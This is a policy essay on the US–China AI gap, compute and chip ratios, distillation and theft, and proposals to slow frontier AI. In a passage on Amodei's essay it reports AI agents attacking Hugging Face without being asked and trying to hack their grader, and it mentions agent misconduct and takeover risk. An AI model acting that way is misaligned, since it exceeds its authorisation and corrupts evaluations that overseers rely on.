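In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and that they might endanger national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". A weaker model can still be dangerous, because it can leak data or help a hacker. That danger is a reason to be careful about using Chinese models, but it does not by itself show that America needs to build faster.

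American officials and AI executives took comfort in a lag of six to 12 months, Axios reported in July. CNAS drew a more worrying conclusion from a similar estimate of three to 12 months. Its *Red Lines* (2026) described Chinese AI as a military, cyber and biological risk and asked the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. It noted that DeepSeek's R1 had scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. That danger depends on whether a model has passed some threshold, which it can do while staying eight months behind.

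News coverage of the gap changed faster than the measurements did. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covered the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, Axios declared that the American lead had been erased, and in September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In November, Ahmed warned in a headline that Chinese models might fall behind.

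UK AISI uses the lag more narrowly, as a warning period before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. Four months gives defenders little time to prepare, whichever country is ahead.

These estimates all describe a period when American companies were moving as fast as they could. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how large the gap would be if America did. China's AI capability comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American models and smuggled hardware. If the lag is eight months, Chinese companies might catch up eight months after an American pause, or they might slow down too because they would have less to copy.

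## Whether commercial scale secures a lasting national lead

Private spending on AI can secure a lasting national lead only if American companies have far more chips, money and electricity than their Chinese rivals and can stop those rivals from copying what they build. The country also has to benefit from their success. American companies do have far more chips and money, but there is much less evidence that they can keep their discoveries to themselves, or that a company's lead automatically becomes its country's.

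### Counting the chips

Analysts usually measure compute by counting AI chips of each type and converting them into equivalents of one standard chip, often Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The result depends on whose chips they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but they also rent chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping this practice in August, after Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

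Parrack's estimate of nine to one compares the two countries' entire AI sectors, including the compute that serves customers. The ratio of 11 to one that Anthropic cites does not contradict it, because that ratio is a study's forecast of what would happen if Washington tightened China's access to American chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, shows how much that condition matters. The research firm compares the compute installed in America with all the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. It expects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027, or 12 to one if Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws permission to sell the H200. Because these measures would roughly double the ratio, about half the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027 depends on smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales.

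### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, forecasts that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire multiplied the performance of future chips, taken from both companies' published plans, by the number of chips each might make. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

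| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Average Huawei chip compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5% | 28% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% | 14% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% | 5% |

Huawei's share falls even though it at least doubles its chip output each year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. These figures use McGuire's most generous assumptions about Huawei. If Huawei makes half as many chips, its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, quoted the figures less favourable to its case.

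Epoch AI's newer estimate for 2026 is similar. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output at about 25 times Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older SemiAnalysis report, calculated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's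 processors a year if it made nothing else, but those processors are of limited use without memory.

More memory will not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but the advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12–18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028.

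Smuggled chips have probably helped China more than a year of Huawei's production. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, equivalent to about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

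Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them. This can work well for some tasks, but Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

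### Money and electricity

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years. In McGuire's broader comparison, American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and will invest nine times as much by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot buy enough chips. If so, the spending gap is largely another effect of the chip gap, and would narrow if Chinese companies could buy more chips.

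American developers also have many more paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This is good evidence for the competitiveness argument, because revenue can pay for more chips, which let a company train better models and serve more customers. A Chinese developer that gives its models away needs another way to fund new ones.

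China has the advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and is building power plants much faster. American data centres still used more electricity than Chinese ones in 2024, at 184–231 terawatt-hours compared with an estimated 140, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. China has therefore needed only a small share of its power for AI.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose Huawei's chips need 4 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, nearly three times what an H100 needs. A year of Huawei's production would then draw 3.5 gigawatts, less than 1% of the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at about 2 kilowatts each, would draw nearly 12 gigawatts. If all of them were installed in the United States, they would use almost a quarter of the 51 gigawatts the country added that year.

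China therefore has enough electricity to run inefficient chips, and American companies have good reason to want power lines built faster. But spare electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. It will matter more if Chinese factories solve their memory problem, since China could then install new chips faster than American companies can connect theirs to the grid.

### From a compute ratio to months

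America's ninefold advantage in compute has given it a lead of only four to eight months, partly because the compute needed for a frontier training run grows so quickly. McGuire reports that it has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with one-ninth of the compute could carry out a training run as large as today's largest in log 9/log 4.2 years, or about 18 months.

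However, individual companies train the models, and several leading ones divide America's compute between them. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. For that ratio, the same formula predicts a lag of 10 or 11 months, which is much closer to the measured lag. Better training methods or copying could explain the remaining difference, or the formula may be too crude.

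Parrack also expects 3.5 times the compute to make research only about 1.9 times faster, since many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. This is close to a square-root rule (√3.5 is 1.87), under which a developer would have to quadruple its compute to double the speed of its research.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute may also change a great deal by 2030. Rhodium Group's scenarios for that year range from three to one, if Washington lets China rent American compute and Chinese chipmakers do well, to 17 to one, if Washington enforces strict controls and Chinese chipmakers do badly. If the controls are strict but Chinese chipmakers succeed, the ratio is five to one. Rhodium Group's earlier study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticised Washington's belief that it could "lock in" its advantage. America is very likely to have more compute than China for several years,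 but how much more depends on American policy and Chinese chip production as well as on how fast American companies build.

### Distillation, theft and published research

A Chinese developer needs less compute if it can copy what an American developer has already worked out. It can distill an American model by training its own model on a large number of the American model's answers, which it can collect through an account without access to the model's parameters.

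In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek measured how well a smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers. It trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen-32B, a model much smaller than R1. One copy learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and solved 47% of the problems from a school mathematics contest. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

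In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used in its own experiment with Qwen, so this campaign alone probably explains little of its general ability, although a few well-chosen answers can teach a valuable skill. Anthropic is an interested party, but it cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data.

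Stealing a model's trained parameters, or weights, would be far worse, because the thief would get the whole model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters fits on a few portable drives, and an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in just over six hours. In the best-known leak, which required no spying, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered the model to approved researchers.

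Some thefts of methods are also documented. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working with Chinese technology companies, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details of the company's research, but not its models. Executives believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Neither case shows how much a Chinese model improved as a result, and because spies try to avoid detection, the known cases may leave out successful thefts.

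Much of the most valuable knowledge was never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, in 2017. OpenAI was more careful with o1, its first reasoning model, and hid the training method and the model's full reasoning when it released a preview in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a method that worked, which American developers could then read. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly what it looks like, can save a competitor years of searching.

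### When selling AI helps a competitor

Faster scaling best protects the American lead in assets that can't be downloaded, such as chips. A company that steals a model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China's shortage of compute hurts it most in running models at this scale, because American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. They can use the rest to serve more users and try more approaches.

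Scaling does less to protect the models themselves. If Chinese companies can copy each American model eight months after its release, they will stay eight months behind however fast American companies go. Faster progress may widen the gap in ability over those eight months, but Chinese companies can then copy each advance too. As American companies grow, distillation campaigns also become easier to hide among their customers' accounts, and more employees and suppliers could leak secrets.

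A company can limit copying by keeping its best model to itself or to a few partners, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. But it then earns less of the revenue that commercial scaling is supposed to provide. Better security would avoid this tradeoff. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take it overnight, and does not think frontier labs are on track to protect themselves against a determined state.

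American data centres also help Chinese models reach customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China does not make enough chips to serve those users itself. If the goal is for the world to run on American technology, American chips and cloud services are succeeding here, but American models are failing. Building more data centres would not determine which country's models they run.

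### What Jeffrey Ding's history suggests about adoption

A country might lead in inventing a technology and still gain less from it than a competitor that uses it better. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and eventually change many industries. They take decades to raise productivity because businesses have to reorganise their work and train people to use them.

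The book challenges the theory that a country becomes a great power by dominating an important new industry and taking the early profits. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemistry and synthetic dyes. The United States did not match German science, but it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and grew into the larger economic power. A century later, many people expected Japan to overtake America because its companies were strong in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding argues that America stayed ahead because more of its economy learned to use computers.

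In Ding's account, the countries that benefit most have many ordinary engineers and good links between universities and industry, not just a few brilliant laboratories. If AI follows the same pattern, an eight-month lead in models will matter much less than whether hospitals, factories and small businesses can use them.

In a 2023 article, Ding compared China's international rankings in innovation with its rankings in diffusion, or how well technology spreads through the economy. China's average rank was about 14th for innovation and 47th for diffusion, so people who judge China by its best laboratories may overestimate its economic power.

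Ding's theory might not apply to AGI. An AI that does most cognitive tasks might do much of the work needed to adopt it, such as redesigning factories and training workers, which electricity could not do. America's compute would then be a large advantage in adoption as well as research. Parrack estimates that even with models of equal ability, America could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. These AI workers would still need customers, permission to act and, for much of the economy, machines to control.

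### Who uses AI more

Estimates of AI use conflict on which country is ahead. Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16% in China. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or more than a third of the population. Microsoft bases its estimates on adjusted data about the use of its own products, so they are likely to be less reliable for China, where people mostly use Chinese apps. The Chinese figure comes from a survey and can include people who rarely use AI.

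Business surveys can also count a company where one manager has tried a chatbot the same as a company that has rebuilt its customer service around one. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But 24% of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese. The US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of every size, found in late 2025 that only about one in six used AI.

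China's advantage is clearer in factories. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots do not use advanced AI, but they give China more machines that better AI could control and more engineers who know how to install them.

JPMorganChase describes the two countries as making different bets, America on frontier capability and China on adoption and integration with physical systems. Astral Codex Ten calls China's strategy "fast follow". On this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts a lag of one or two years, copies American advances and tries to win with applications. The measured lag is already shorter than the one or two years this strategy accepts.

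A fast follower does badly if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, but quite well if AI spreads slowly. So the case for scaling faster depends on how quickly AI will change the economy, and current adoption figures are not enough to predict that.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI might increase military power sooner than it increases economic growth. Anthropic's policy paper claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks of its development. That claim assumes the government can use a company's model as it wishes, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that the government may not be able to.

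In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any such restrictions, and in early 2026 officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from defence work.

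In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

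The government thus cut itself off from one of the country's leading developers while arguing that America must use its lead in AI against China. Whether one blames Anthropic for setting conditions or the Pentagon for refusing them, a private lead did not automatically become a military one. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse their government, so Beijing might make better military use of a slightly weaker model.

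The damage was limited because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified work. That was possible because several American companies have models of similar quality. If one company reached superintelligence well before the others, which is the scenario in the military argument for scaling, the government would have no equivalent supplier and would have to accept that company's terms or take control by force of law.

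## What slowing down would cost, and whether China would slow too

The testing and transparency laws that American states have passed cost AI developers too little to have much effect on the lead over China. Deliberately slowing down would reduce that lead more. The United States could probably slow down for some months without losing its lead, and for longer if China stays short of chips. Nobody knows whether Beijing would slow down too, because Washington has not publicly offered it a deal.

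### The price of safety rules

Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the largest developers must publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, check whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and warn the government if so. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of those checks from the budgets of two non-profits that already test models, about $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allowed $25 million for a large company, which is at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost to train.

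People who work at AI labs told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates are likely to ask for next. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

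The training budget is the least certain number in this estimate. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, $25 million of testing would add 2.5%. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to matter. The compute in frontier training runs has been growing about 4.2-fold a year, so a 2% increase in cost sets a developer back about five days (log 1.02/log 4.2 years). Alexander also imagines ten rules that each add 10%. Together they would double the cost of training and set a developer back nearly six months, about as long as the measured American lead. Enough rules could seriously handicap developers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act add far less cost than that.

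Delay could matter more than money. A law that held back each finished model for a month would take a month off a six-month lead in the models that customers can buy. It would shorten the research lead much less, since the developer could work on its next model in the meantime.

Chip policy has a far larger effect than any of these laws. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing the chip sales to China that the administration was considering when Alexander wrote would cut the advantage to about two to one. Beijing has since turned away many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell, so the last figure now looks too pessimistic. Still, anyone who opposes a 1% cost because of China should worry much more about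 smuggling. Alexander points out that David Sacks fought safety regulation while trying to loosen the chip controls.

Some rules for the users of AI could do more harm than rules for its developers. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required institutions that use AI in decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. OpenAI can easily pay lawyers to handle such duties, but a school or a small business might decide not to use AI. China's strength is in putting AI to use, so American rules that discourage its use could help China most.

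Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, argues that regulation helps America compete, and Alexander gives some reasons why it might. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models' weights, and precautions against an AI escaping also help keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent a disaster that would frighten Congress into passing drastic ones. The security argument is the best of these, because a lead is worth nothing if China steals it, although a company can report its security practices without improving them.

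Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal in October that it is completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than none, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. That is a reasonable objection to detailed rules about how to build a model, but a weaker one to a duty to test models and report the results, which can help a government understand what it is regulating.

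### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly, which went much further than asking for testing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

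He thinks slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can teach them a lot, and he believes that even "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress, though they may need the government's help because of antitrust law. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

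China limits how far the second step can go. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because if they slowed more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He expects those projects to take the risks that American companies avoid. Even if the projects avoided an accident, he writes, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

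But the American lead is only about four to eight months, and Amodei wants to gain a year or two. He hopes to make up the difference by slowing China through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and a crackdown on distillation. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he believes these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. In May, Anthropic projected a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough. If that estimate is too high, the slowdown allowed under Amodei's rule would be shorter than he thinks is needed.

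Slowing China could also make the period more dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were nearing AGI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again combined restraint at home with pressure abroad. He outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace the frontier more generally. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answered the objection about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage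 to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and opposed any broad federal override of state safety laws.

Other executives quickly supported the September essay in general terms. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in independent evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Hassabis thought the details needed work but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). None of the three said in these replies how much slower a company would go.

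Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. An evaluator that a company invites in can report that the company is going too fast but cannot make it stop. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this by writing evaluators into law.

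### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

In a study for Forethought, Avi Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines whether America would lose too much by it. Pacing here means limiting the compute that companies use for research and development.

Parrack argues in part that haste causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. OpenAI might have progressed just as fast at a steadier pace. That is plausible, but it does not show that the whole industry would lose no time by slowing down, since a company without such setbacks would have no delays to avoid.

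A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the American lab cut its research compute to the Chinese lab's level, the two would advance equally fast. The American lab would then use 29% of its present research compute (1/3.5) and work at 53% of its present speed (1/1.9). With twice the Chinese lab's research compute, it would work at about three-quarters of its present speed and should still pull further ahead.

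But if American labs already do research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have grown steadily. Instead, it has mostly stayed between four and eight months. Chinese labs must be making up the difference somehow, most likely by copying. An American lab that slowed its research to the Chinese pace would probably lose ground, at least until Chinese labs ran out of American advances to copy. That is why tilmanr and Schaeffer want to stop distillation before American companies slow down. They think it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is easier to stop than the other ways China draws on American work, such as espionage and hiring researchers who return from America.

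Parrack also calculates how much compute America would have left for using AI. Suppose America has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China spends half of its compute on research. An American lab could match the whole Chinese research effort with 0.5 units. That would leave America with 8.5 units and China with 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one.

But America has several leading labs, and each might want to match China separately. If n labs do, the ratio is (9 − 0.5n)/0.5, or 18 − n, so each additional lab lowers it by one. The starting ratio matters more. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts America's compute at roughly seven times China's, and Rhodium Group's lowest scenario for 2030 is three to one. The table shows the ratio of America's remaining compute to China's in each case.

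| American labs that each match China's research | Total compute 9 to 1 | Total compute 7 to 1 | Total compute 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17 | 13 | 5 |
| Three | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Five | 13 | 9 | 1 |

With seven or nine times China's compute, America has enough for the duplication. But if it had only three times as much and five labs each insisted on keeping up with all of China, the country would have no more compute left for its economy and armed forces than China has. Pacing is feasible largely because of the chip gap, and would become much less so if export controls failed or Chinese factories caught up.

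The figure of 17 is also a little high, because it assumes that China would use half its compute for research. If China used a tenth, one American lab could match it and leave a ratio of 8.9 to 0.9, or just under ten to one. Matching China would also take a substantial share of each lab's compute. If China used half its compute for research and five labs shared America's compute equally, each lab would have 1.8 and would need 28% of it (0.5/1.8) to match China's research.

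If China could steal every new American model, it would not need to do its own research and could use all its compute to run the models. America's advantage would then be 8.5 to one if a single lab did research on that scale, or 6.5 to one if five did. America would still have many more AI workers than China, but they would be no better than China's.

Such theft seems possible given the security at the labs. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a cybersecurity start-up, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A state could presumably do more. Harjas concludes that American labs should not advance the frontier until they can keep such attackers out, and Parrack also lists time to improve security as a benefit of pacing. But extra time helps only if companies use it to improve security, and neither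 Altman nor Musk mentioned security in his reply.

How strict the limit is matters a great deal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and studying safety. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

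Judging by Parrack's ratio, such a cap would probably use up the American advantage in research. An American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could use 15% of it for capabilities research, which is 0.525 times the Chinese lab's total compute. If the Chinese lab used half its compute for research, the two would be almost level. If it used 64%, like the company in the example, it would have over a fifth more research compute than the American lab. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

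The opposite worry is that if America lost the lead even briefly, it would never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that America could always have caught up with the Soviet Union in missiles by building more of them, whereas in AI the country in front uses its better models to build still better ones. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up.

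Chinese labs have trailed the frontier by only months for the past three years, which is hard to reconcile with Brose's claim. Self-improvement could make the claim true in future. But compute would then matter even more, because it determines how many AI researchers a country can run, and America would start with better models and several times the compute. Brose's argument is a strong reason not to fall behind, but a much weaker one for refusing to give up any of the lead.

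### Objections in Washington

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reported. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who also opposed a moratorium because of China, said AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Qi.

President Trump was more hostile. He said that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Grech reports that he also called the premise of the slowdown a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the slowdown by 17 September, five days after endorsing it. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments also said halting AI was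 not an option.

Few of these objections address what Amodei proposed. He had said that pacing does not mean halting training, and his plan already allows for the possibility that China will not cooperate. Bessent's argument holds against an indefinite pause, which would eventually let China pass, but not against a slowdown shorter than the American lead, because America would still be ahead afterward even if China never slowed.

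Amodei himself does not claim to have solved the problem. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Politicians also have some reason to consider it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% that it was too slow, according to josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*

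Bessent also did not act as if agreement with China were impossible. He announced plans in May for a safety protocol with China, and he was due to lead the American side in a dialogue on AI in September, before Xi Jinping's visit, though the Center for American Progress noted a report that AI would not come up. The government would have little reason to hold such talks if it were certain that China would refuse.

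### How Beijing replied

China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry, responding to a separate American warning about distillation, called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

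State media focused on the measures against China. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian, who helps run an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

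Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted in Qi's article that no American company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Bessent says almost exactly the same about China. Neither side has tested its belief that the other would cheat.

The contradiction Xiang identified is a real weakness of Amodei's plan. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask, if America wants help with safety while denying China advanced chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" American negotiators could offer to relax some of the chip controls in return for limits they could verify. But the controls are also what makes it safe for America to slow down first, so trading them away would make slowing down riskier. Amodei wants to keep them whatever China does, which leaves him little to offer except safety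 itself.

That offer would mean more if Chinese leaders were frightened of advanced AI. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that advocates of a slowdown have to properly scare China as well as American sceptics. There are some signs of official concern. ABC News reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But a security ministry may be as worried about leaks, foreign spies or political dissent as about AI that escapes control.

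Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. His reading of Chinese policy documents suggests that Beijing is mainly interested in adopting AI. If Chan (2026) is right, America has less to fear from slowing down, because China is not about to overtake it. But Chinese leaders would also have less reason to sign an agreement, since they would be accepting inspections to prevent something they do not expect to happen soon.

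Before Trump received Xi for a state visit in late September, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that the risk of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. After the visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline could be valuable if, say, a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese hospital and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

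### What China's own rules show

Chinese AI companies already work under stricter rules than American ones in some respects. Since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering them to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, the government has also required labels on AI-generated content.

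China's rules weaken the claim that regulation would make America lose its lead. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier even though they have had far fewer chips and have had to satisfy censors before each public release, though they might be closer without the rules.

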